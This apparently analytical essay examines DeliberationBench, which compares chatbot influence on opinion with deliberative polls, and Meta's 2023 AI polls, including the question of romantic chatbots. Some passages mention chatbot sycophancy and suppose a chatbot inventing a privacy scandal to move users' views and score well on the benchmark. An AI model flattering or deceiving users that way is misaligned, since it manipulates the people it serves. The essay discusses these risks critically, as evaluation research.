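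The comparison with the travel group is weaker than it first appears. That group was a third as large, so its average changes had about 1.7 times as much random error, which makes an association harder to detect. A significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in the other do not establish that the groups differ, and the published results do not include a direct test of that difference.

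The six models had similar effects. Opinion changes differed significantly between models on only one of the 12 topics, emission targets (p = 0.01), and one such result in 12 tests is unsurprising. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. On a single AI proposal, a difference between two models would have had to be roughly 0.7 points to be statistically significant, which is larger than most changes in the polls. So the experiment rules out very large differences between models, but not moderate ones.

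Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable. They rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities, even though the two models had similar effects on their views. Developers therefore can't assume that feedback on whether users liked a reply will show how it influenced them.

### Where they differed

Chatbot conversations did not bring people closer together as deliberation had:

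| Measure | Change in the polls | Change after chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of ratings, political proposals | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Standard deviation of ratings, AI proposals | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

A chatbot can match the average change in a poll without narrowing the gap between parties. In 2019, poll participants discussed a government-funded bond for every newborn. Fishkin and colleagues found that support fell by 3.31 points among Democrats and 1.33 among Republicans, which narrowed the gap between them from 4.14 points to 2.16. If the parties were the same size, a chatbot that lowered support by 2.32 points in each would produce the same average change but leave the gap at 4.14 points.

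Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, may explain the difference, though they did not test this. It is a reasonable guess because someone in a deliberative poll has to listen to people who disagree, while a chatbot user may hear only a more articulate version of their own opinion.

However, the evidence that chatbots spread opinions out is uncertain. The increase in spread was significant compared with people's earlier ratings, but not compared with the travel group (p = 0.07). Deliberation may also explain less of the narrowing in the polls than the table suggests. Across the four countries in the 2023 chatbot poll, Goyal and colleagues found that the variance of ratings typically fell by 9.3% among participants and by 5.8% among controls. A standard deviation of 2.7 would therefore fall by about 0.13 points among participants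 and 0.08 among controls. More than half of the narrowing on AI proposals might have happened without any discussion.

### What the comparison leaves out

Hewitt and colleagues measured deliberation by the simple change between the two surveys. They describe no adjustment for the polls' own control groups in the paper or the supplement.

This probably matters little for many of the political proposals. The 844 controls in the 2019 poll barely changed their views, and California Forward's *Deliberative Approach to Energy and Climate Challenges Shows How to Bring Americans Together* reports little change among the 671 controls in 2021.

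The AI proposals are more of a problem, because for most of them the benchmark relies on a change that nobody has clearly attributed to deliberation. Chang and colleagues compared American participants with controls on 35 of the benchmark's 36 AI proposals. Ratings of at most three proposals changed significantly more among participants than among controls, and chance alone would produce about two such results. The American control group was small, so deliberation may well have affected ratings of more proposals than that.

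A cause common to both studies could create a false match between the opinion changes in the poll and those with chatbots, although random error in the poll changes would not. For example, American controls in 2023 also turned against the secret use of past conversations, perhaps because the first survey made them think about privacy. A chatbot conversation could prompt the same thought, and opinion would then move as it did in the poll just because people had considered the question for longer. Subtracting the control groups' changes and repeating the analysis would help test this.

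Both studies also used the same scale. A proposal that starts near 10 has little room to rise in either study, which could make the two sets of changes look more alike. This is unlikely to explain much of the result for the 35 AI proposals, because Americans' average ratings of them started between 3.30 and 7.50.

Hewitt and colleagues also report that the association remained significant within political parties and among people with similar initial opinions. The result for parties is reassuring, but regression to the mean could produce the result for initial opinions. Suppose a proposal's opponents initially rate it 2 on average, and the test-retest correlation is 0.6. Without persuasion, their average rating would rise by 2 points if the whole sample's average is 7, but by only 0.8 if it is 4. Opponents of popular proposals would therefore move up the most in both studies. The effect should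 be smaller in the chatbot experiment because people answered twice within minutes, but the pattern would be the same.

Finally, a correlation doesn't measure how far people move, or whether they move in the right direction. If deliberation changed three ratings by −0.4, −0.1 and +0.2 points and a chatbot changed them by −1.2, −0.3 and +0.6, the correlation would be 1 although the chatbot's changes were three times as large. It would also be 1 if the chatbot's changes were +0.1, +0.4 and +0.7, although the first two are in the wrong direction. Anyone using the benchmark should look at the individual changes as well.

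### Whether a similar direction means a good influence

The benchmark assumes that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of good influences such as new information, reflection and discussion. Kroner Dale and colleagues state this assumption openly.

Fishkin and colleagues offer a theory of why this should be so, based on the psychologist Ziva Kunda's distinction between reasoning to reach an accurate conclusion and reasoning to reach a conclusion one already favors. Kunda found that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments or think those judgments will have consequences. Deliberative polls create both conditions, because participants explain their reasons to strangers and have reason to think their views will matter.

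The theory is plausible, but the evidence on what changes minds in these polls is mixed, and participants' ratings may depend partly on who else was in their room. The theory also gives a reason to doubt the comparison with chatbots, because someone chatting alone does not have to defend an opinion to anyone who disagrees. Even if deliberation works as Fishkin and colleagues believe, a chatbot could produce the same change in opinion in another way.

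A chatbot could invent a privacy scandal to turn users against the secret use of past conversations. Opinion would move as it did in the 2023 poll, and the chatbot would score well. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model leaves people better informed and represents different viewpoints fairly.

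The experiment would have been more informative if it had included one model told to mislead users and another told to argue for only one side, to check whether they scored lower. All six models tested behaved normally and had similar effects, so it is still unclear how well the benchmark identifies a harmful one.

Another problem is that the principle concerns how deliberation would have changed a particular user's opinion, but the data are averages for different groups of people. A chatbot could match the average change in the poll while moving half its users in the wrong direction and the other half too far in the right one.

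All the data come from the United States, and the standard would sometimes differ in other countries. Deliberation made Spanish participants more favorable to chatbots being as humanlike as possible if the user is informed. For Americans, Chang and colleagues estimated an effect of −0.30 points, which was not statistically significant. A chatbot that made people more favorable to the idea would therefore shift opinion in the same direction as deliberation in Spain, but perhaps not in the United States. Hewitt and colleagues add that the case for deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy, and that communitarian or Confucian traditions may have other ideas of good influence.

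Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since 2019, and they expect many of their other questions to need new polls soon. The AI questions are probably among the most urgent to repeat, since participants answered them in October 2023.

### Why the researchers do not want models trained on it

Kroner Dale and colleagues say that developers should not use DeliberationBench as a training target, and that a correlation of 1 is not necessarily the best result. They treat a correlation of zero, and especially a negative correlation, as a reason to investigate.

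A chatbot may sometimes do better than a deliberative poll. If it corrects an error in the briefing, users may move in the opposite direction from the poll's participants, and a developer who trained on the benchmark would penalize the correction. The researchers also have to assume that another random sample of people would have changed their minds in much the same way, which nobody has established for these proposals. If developers trained a model to reproduce the poll's changes, a high score would no longer be evidence that the model's influence was good.

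Hewitt and colleagues want people to examine large disagreements one at a time and be especially suspicious of any that benefit the model's developer. That is sensible, but a developer can also influence the standard that models are compared with. Meta makes Llama, one of the six models, and helped choose the topics for the 2023 poll. If the poll had shifted opinions toward the company's interests, a chatbot that did the same would match it, and there would be no disagreement to investigate.

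The researchers hope that developers will eventually publish results from the benchmark when they release a model. Because experiments with thousands of people are slow, they plan to test each new model on simulated users first and recruit real people only if the results look unusual. The simulations would need careful checking, especially for whether opinions converge. *Can LLMs deliberate?* reports that discussion brought the opinions of human groups closer together but drove those of AI groups further apart. That study used a different setting, in which AI models talked to one another. But if simulated users had the same tendency, they could raise false alarms about a chatbot or hide a real difference between chatbots and deliberation.

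## Which survey should guide AI behavior

When the two surveys in a deliberative poll give different results, a developer who wants to follow public opinion has to choose one or combine them. One question from the 2023 poll, whether a chatbot may act as a user's romantic partner, is a good test of these options because participants were divided on it in both surveys.

### Whether a chatbot may be a romantic partner

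The reporter from Democracy Technologies watched one group discuss whether informed users should be able to use chatbots "in any way they like, including romantic relationships". The first speaker had no problem with it and mentioned *Her*, a film about a lonely man who falls in love with a voice assistant. Another participant found the idea creepy, but on reflection thought it might be less harmful than prostitution.

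Participants also rated a proposal to train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship. Chang and colleagues report these percentages for the first and second surveys:

| Country | Support for any use, including romance, if users are informed | Opposition to it | Support for friendly companionship only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 37.6 → 37.7 | 43.8 → 45.7 | 72.5 → 78.2 |
| Germany | 25.7 → 37.2 | 50.2 → 50.5 | 77.7 → 77.8 |
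| Spain | 30.1 → 37.2 | 47.9 → 47.4 | 69.5 → 76.6 |
| United States | 37.1 → 36.6 | 47.4 → 42.6 | 67.6 → 72.8 |

German support for allowing romance rose by 11.5 percentage points, while about half still opposed it. "Don't know" answers fell by 8.7 percentage points and middle ratings by 3.2, so all the new supporters could have been people who had not taken a side before. Participants' average rating rose by a statistically significant 0.60 points compared with the control group. But the control group started about a point higher, so regression to the mean may account for part of the difference.

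After deliberation, 37.2% of German participants supported letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, and 77.8% supported training chatbots to avoid them. These shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of participants must have supported both proposals, compared with at least 3.4% before deliberation. A developer would have to ask them whether they wanted companionship as the default and romance as an option for people who ask for it, or had not noticed the conflict.

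### The case for the second survey

The argument for second-wave ratings has three premises: rules should follow people's considered judgments, deliberation produces such judgments, and a representative sample can stand in for the public. Fishkin's writings support all three.

Considered judgments are an attractive basis for a rule covering millions of people, because people can apply their values better when they know a policy's likely effects. Someone who wants chatbots to relieve loneliness might rate romantic chatbots differently after hearing that users could become dependent on them.

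Hewitt and colleagues add an argument about autonomy. They think participants in a deliberative poll change their minds mainly "by recognizing reasons they endorse", rather than because outside forces steer them. This is a good reason to respect a participant's new opinion, but a weaker reason to impose the resulting rule on people who did not take part, because they have not had the chance to consider those reasons.

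It is harder to establish how far deliberation produces considered judgments. In 2023, small groups of about ten people had roughly three minutes to discuss each proposal. Participants also had a briefing and expert sessions, but many still could not say what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate.

One way to check whether people have thought a question through is to see whether their answers fit together. Participants also rated a proposal that users should be allowed to interact with chatbots in any way they like within the law, whether or not they are informed. Anyone who supports this should also support letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, at least where that is legal. Yet average ratings for the broad freedom were higher in every country. The table shows the gap, in points, between the two averages:

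| Country | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2.17 → 1.93 | 2.00 → 1.44 |
| Germany | 2.15 → 1.05 | 1.28 → 1.02 |
| Spain | 1.45 → 1.25 | 1.30 → 0.94 |
| United States | 0.95 → 0.47 | 1.01 → 0.89 |

The second answers were more consistent in every country, whether or not people had deliberated. The gap shrank by an average of 0.51 points among participants and 0.33 among controls, though in Brazil and Spain it shrank more among controls. Having already thought about the questions once may therefore explain much of the improvement. This check covers only one pair of proposals, but the lab could use its individual records to repeat it on others.

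Chang and colleagues conclude that the results generalize to each country's population. A large ordinary poll could check this for the survey taken before deliberation, since the claim is about what the population already thinks. It is much harder to check for the survey taken after deliberation, where the claim is about what the population would think if everyone deliberated.

Only 9.4% of the people YouGov interviewed deliberated, and the format may put some people off. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans to test whether using AI in deliberation lowers trust and willingness to take part, and they describe an "AI penalty". If people who distrust AI avoid discussions run by software, the sample will be too favorable to AI. This did not obviously happen in Germany in 2023, where participants started out warier of romantic chatbots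 than the control group.

The public also may not be the right group to represent. Before deliberating, Americans who had used AI chatbots were 20 to 30 points more favorable to unrestricted use, including romance, than those who had not. A sample of the whole population gives a lot of weight to people who will never want a romantic chatbot. That is appropriate if such chatbots affect society in general, for example by changing how people treat human partners, but less so if they mainly affect their users.

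### Objections to informed preferences as a standard

Philosophers have long debated whether what people would want if they knew more should override what they want now. Peter Railton, for example, defines a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to want. A deliberative poll applies a modest version of this idea to public policy by giving priority to the opinions people reach with better, though still incomplete, information.

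Connie Rosati objects that full information might change someone so much that their informed opinions would have no obvious authority over the person they were before. A weekend of discussion is unlikely to change anyone that much. But a deliberative poll has a related problem, because most of the people who will live with the rule did not take part in the deliberation.

In Brazil, for example, support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by about 30 points among participants aged 18 to 24. That age group made up 15.5% of the 336 participants, or about 52 people. A rule based on their new opinion would apply to millions of young Brazilians who may still hold the old one.

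The political theorist Cristina Lafont makes this objection to small deliberative bodies in general. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) summarizes her view that they are a "shortcut" that requires other citizens to defer blindly to the participants. Even if the second survey accurately predicts what I would conclude after deliberating, I have not reached that conclusion and may not know the reasons for it.

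Lafont objects to the authority given to the second survey. Fishkin can reply that the survey is only meant to represent what the public would think under good conditions, but this addresses only its accuracy. A better response would be to publish the participants' reasons, so that other people can judge them, or to let far more people deliberate. The Stanford platform makes the second option more realistic because it does not need human moderators.

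There may also be no single informed opinion to discover. A briefing on romantic chatbots could focus on loneliness, emotional dependence or the effects on users' human relationships. All three briefings could be accurate and balanced, yet lead participants to different conclusions. Organizers could test this by randomly assigning each half of a sample one of two briefings approved by the same experts. If the two groups' second-wave ratings differed substantially, a developer would have less reason to treat either set as the public's considered judgment.

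Better information also does not settle who should have a say in a question. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what someone wants for themselves, from external preferences, which are about what other people should have. He argued that external preferences should not decide what people are free to do. A German who opposes romantic chatbots might not want one, or might think nobody should have one. Deliberation could make the external preference better informed, but Dworkin's objection would still apply.

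### The case for the first survey

First-wave ratings describe people as they will be when they use the product. Almost nobody who opens a chatbot will have read a 50-page briefing or questioned a panel of experts. Unprepared reactions are therefore better evidence of what will surprise or offend users than the opinions of people who have spent a weekend on the subject. For example, a developer who follows the second survey on how often chatbots should identify themselves should expect complaints from Americans who still want a reminder in every reply.

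However, between 36% and 41% of participants in each country had never tried ChatGPT or a similar chatbot when they answered the first survey. A developer designing for existing customers could get a better description of them by surveying them directly.

Ratings from the first survey are less exposed to the organizer's influence because participants answer before they see the briefing or hear the experts, but the organizer still writes the questions. In the first German survey, 50.1% of participants supported letting people use chatbots in any lawful way, informed or not. Only 25.7% supported letting informed users do as they liked when the proposal mentioned romance. In the second survey, these figures were 47.3% and 37.2%. The wording mattered less after deliberation on this subject, so the second survey may sometimes be less vulnerable to the organizer's choice of words.

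Ordinary surveys are much easier to repeat because they need no briefing, software or panel of experts, and they take each person minutes instead of a weekend. For the same reasons, they can also be larger. YouGov interviewed about 4,000 people in each country, which gives a margin of error of about 1.5 points on a percentage near 50, compared with about 5 points for 400 participants.

Defenders of the second survey reply that a large sample does not help if many of the answers are guesses, because random guesses do not cancel out in an average. Suppose 70% of people have settled opinions that average 3 on the 0–10 scale, and the other 30% pick numbers at random, averaging 5. The overall average is then 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5, or 3.6. The guesses make the public look less opposed than the people with settled opinions are, and a larger survey would still give 3.6.

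"Don't know" is a more useful answer than a guess. In Germany, 13.3% of participants initially had no opinion on romantic chatbots, which gives developers a reason to explain their policies instead of assuming people understand them. A first survey would be more informative if it asked people how sure they were and whether they had thought about the question before. Developers could then separate many of the guesses from firm opinions without holding a discussion.

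### How sponsors can influence the results

A company that pays for a deliberative poll has an interest in the answers. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 poll, and all four had many Meta users. Its staff helped choose the discussion topics, and Meta says it develops the educational materials with the Stanford lab and other outside experts. It also receives the results of both surveys and the main themes of the discussions. In all 11 national samples for which the lab has published results, views of AI were more favorable in the second survey.

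Some of this influence affects only the second survey, because participants take the first one before the briefing, but influence over the agenda affects both. Meta looks for topics that are important, involve difficult trade-offs and concern a whole area of governance instead of a single product. This is a sensible way to find subjects worth a weekend of discussion, but it also makes participants less likely to judge a particular Meta product. None of the three proposals on romantic chatbots mentions users' ages or whether companies should profit from such relationships, so neither survey measured opinion on those questions.

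Canning Malkin, a researcher on citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that governments rarely approach deliberation neutrally either, and that they fit it to their political circumstances, so that "a ceiling has been set" before anyone chooses the participants. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) describes why Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned such projects, what each project's remit was and what came of it, and compares the projects with the broader aims of deliberative democracy. Those aims include giving people power over decisions, which a company can withhold even when it runs a poll well.

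Meta did not commit in advance to acting on the 2023 results. Democracy Technologies found that some participants were unsure why Meta was consulting them or what would happen to their answers. When asked about this, Kris Rose of Meta called it "a fair question" and said it was understandable that people wanted a real commitment. Meta has accepted limits on its discretion elsewhere by pledging to follow certain decisions about removing content made by the Oversight Board, an independent body it funds, unless doing so would break the law.

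Petit and Oleart provide the most detailed criticism of how organizers can steer such events. They observed a 2023 European Commission citizens' panel on virtual worlds and a 2024 citizens' panel on AI that Belgium ran during its presidency of the Council of the EU. Both introduced participants to the technology with presentations that resembled a trade show. The panels' conclusions largely matched existing EU policy, including more investment in emerging technology and partnerships with private companies. Petit and Oleart argue that technology companies had already shaped this policy through lobbying, and that the panels then made it look as if the public had chosen it, which they call "citizenwashing".

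They acknowledge that a panel agreeing with existing policy is not a problem in itself. Their evidence is observational, with no comparison panel that received a different introduction, so it is unclear how much the framing changed the outcome. They also describe such panels as aiming for consensus, whereas participants in a deliberative poll answer privately. Their concern about framing still applies to Meta's polls, where the company also helps prepare the briefing.

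In 2023, participants shifted toward some conclusions that were inconvenient for Meta, which depends on personal data. Opposition to chatbots secretly using past conversations grew by 11 to 16 points in each country. Support for standardized replies that do not rely on personal data also rose in every country, from 51.0% to 61.2% in Brazil and from 49.4% to 57.0% in Germany. One would not expect these shifts if Meta had simply used the briefing to steer participants toward its commercial interests.

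Sponsors can also influence how people understand the results. Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, wrote that deliberation increased agreement that chatbots should be able to use past conversations if people are informed. Support did rise on average across the four countries, but it fell slightly in Brazil and by 2.6 points in Germany. Spain was the only country where ratings rose significantly more than in the control group. In the United States, participants and controls changed by the same amount. Broxmeyer's summary does not mention the growing opposition to using past conversations without informing people.

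The companies may benefit from these events whatever participants decide. In Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, an organizer of deliberative polls says the 2025 Industry-Wide Forum was meant to tell companies what users want and help them build trust and legitimacy. *Rebuilding Trust*, by Kim, Dale and Tsoir, uses data from the 2023 poll to study whether taking part changes people's trust in the sponsor. Earlier studies of other events had mixed results. An increase in trust would be reasonable if participants had good evidence that Meta would listen to them, but not if they trusted it more only because they enjoyed taking part.

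With the 2024 results, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced several changes in response to feedback on Meta's polls. Meta would publish more about how it uses the results, and the lab would hold calls with past participants to explain what had happened. Meta would also support independent researchers to evaluate the data and publish their own papers. Meta's AI experts also began working with the lab on ways to use AI in the events, such as summarizing themes during discussions.

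Independent access to the data is the most useful of these safeguards, because it lets researchers check claims like Broxmeyer's and run analyses that the lab has not published. Publishing the company's response makes it easier to hold Meta to account. Meta reports, for example, that its 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality directly influenced its decision to offer mute assist, a tool that detects speech in public virtual worlds. But none of these measures gives outsiders control over the agenda, and the work on summaries could give Meta more influence over the process. It would be safer for people outside the company to check any AI summary against the transcripts.

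An essay excerpted in The Living Library, written by someone who had seen Meta's process from the inside, praises the process as a proof of concept for democratic decisions across borders, but argues that a truly democratic one would give participants more power and be more open to the public. In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac proposes giving boards of randomly selected citizens authority over the algorithms of large platforms. This would take power from companies without giving too much of it to governments. It would not resolve Lafont's objection, though, because a few citizens would still be deciding for everyone else.

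### Ways to combine the surveys

A developer could use the survey taken after deliberation for firm rules and the one taken before it for defaults and explanations. Users cannot override a firm rule, so there is a strong case for basing it on the best-informed opinion available. A default should suit people who have not thought about the issue, and an explanation has to make sense to them.

For romantic chatbots in Germany, the second survey would not support a rule that guarantees informed users access, because half of participants opposed it. The first survey would support making friendly companionship the default, with 77.7% in favor. If a user asked for a romantic partner, the chatbot could explain this policy without assuming that the user knows the arguments. But many people never change a default, so it can affect their experience almost as much as a rule.

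A more cautious developer could act only where the surveys agree. In both surveys, more than two-thirds of participants in every country supported limiting chatbots to friendly companionship, so the developer could adopt that limit. But majorities in Brazil also supported letting people use chatbots in any legal way they like, both times, so two rules can each have consistent support and still contradict each other. And where the surveys disagree, the company decides without giving the public a say.

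Counting how many individuals switched sides, among both participants and the control group, would be a better test of whether opinion is settled than the size of the overall change. If the developer treated any change of ten points or more as a warning that opinion is unsettled, it would flag support for allowing romance in Germany but not in the other three countries. However, opposition in Germany barely moved, and most of the change could have come from people forming a first opinion. The developer could also miss unsettled opinion elsewhere. Brazilian participants' average rating hardly changed, but the Brazilian control group's rose from 4.92 to 5.35 without deliberation, and the Spanish control group's rose from 4.38 to 4.76. Both increases were statistically significant, although a few such results are likely by chance among so many comparisons.

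The remaining option is to let users choose. This works well for settings such as how predictable a chatbot should be, which majorities in every country wanted users to control in both surveys. This option is less of a compromise on romance, because in both surveys half of Germans opposed letting informed users choose. A developer who lets users choose on romance is putting individual freedom ahead of both surveys, and would need a justification other than the poll results, such as Dworkin's argument about external preferences.

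User choice also does not protect other people, who have no say in a setting that the user controls. Participants considered whether someone should be able to use a chatbot in their relationships with people who do not know about it. After deliberation, majorities in all four countries were opposed, from 52.3% in Brazil to 67.2% in Spain.

The German evidence makes friendly companionship easy to defend as a default for everyone. It is still an open question whether adults should be able to turn this default off, partly because at least 15% of participants supported both the restriction and the freedom to ignore it. A new survey could ask directly whether chatbots should offer romance to adults who request it, never offer it, or do so only with certain safeguards.

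### How long the answers stay valid

Participants in October 2023 judged chatbots that mainly exchanged text with users. A year later, Stanford CDDRL explained that it was polling again because AI agents could now carry out more complex tasks and AI systems could produce images, video and audio. Chang and colleagues presented the 2024 results as a snapshot of users' views as the technology changed.

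The delay between a poll and a product makes this problem worse. The Stanford lab published the 2023 results in April 2024, six months after the discussions, and Meta says acting on them may take longer still because its forums often deal with long-term questions. Broxmeyer writes that Meta designs the forums around principles partly because technology changes so quickly.

Principles seem to last longer than detailed preferences. Participants in both 2023 and 2024 wanted AI systems to be open about their actions and to give users control, even though the countries and the technology were different. But a developer still has to work out what a principle requires of a new product. In 2023, large majorities supported letting chatbots use past conversations if the user is informed. A chatbot that misunderstands an old conversation may make an irrelevant suggestion, but an agent that can spend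 money might buy the wrong thing, so the user may want to approve the purchase as well as know that the agent remembers past conversations.

Changes in technology are a bigger problem for the second survey than for the first. People answered the second survey after learning how chatbots worked in 2023 and hearing arguments about the risks at that time. If that information is out of date, the second survey's ratings lose part of their advantage over the first's. Ratings from the first survey also go out of date as people gain experience with AI, but a developer can replace them by running another ordinary survey.

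Developers could therefore use frequent ordinary surveys to decide when to hold another deliberation. With 4,000 people in each survey, a change of about 2.2 points in a percentage near 50 would be statistically significant. With 400, the change would have to be about 7 points. Accounting for survey weights would make these figures somewhat larger. A significant change would be a reason to hold another deliberation, though it would not show what people would think afterward.

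To check whether an old result applies to a new kind of product, researchers could ask a random half of a sample about a chatbot and the other half about an agent that can spend the user's money. If the second group objected much more to the use of past conversations, developers should not apply the 2023 result to agents. Similar answers would be more reassuring but not conclusive, because people who have not deliberated may not have thought about what could go wrong when an agent can spend money.
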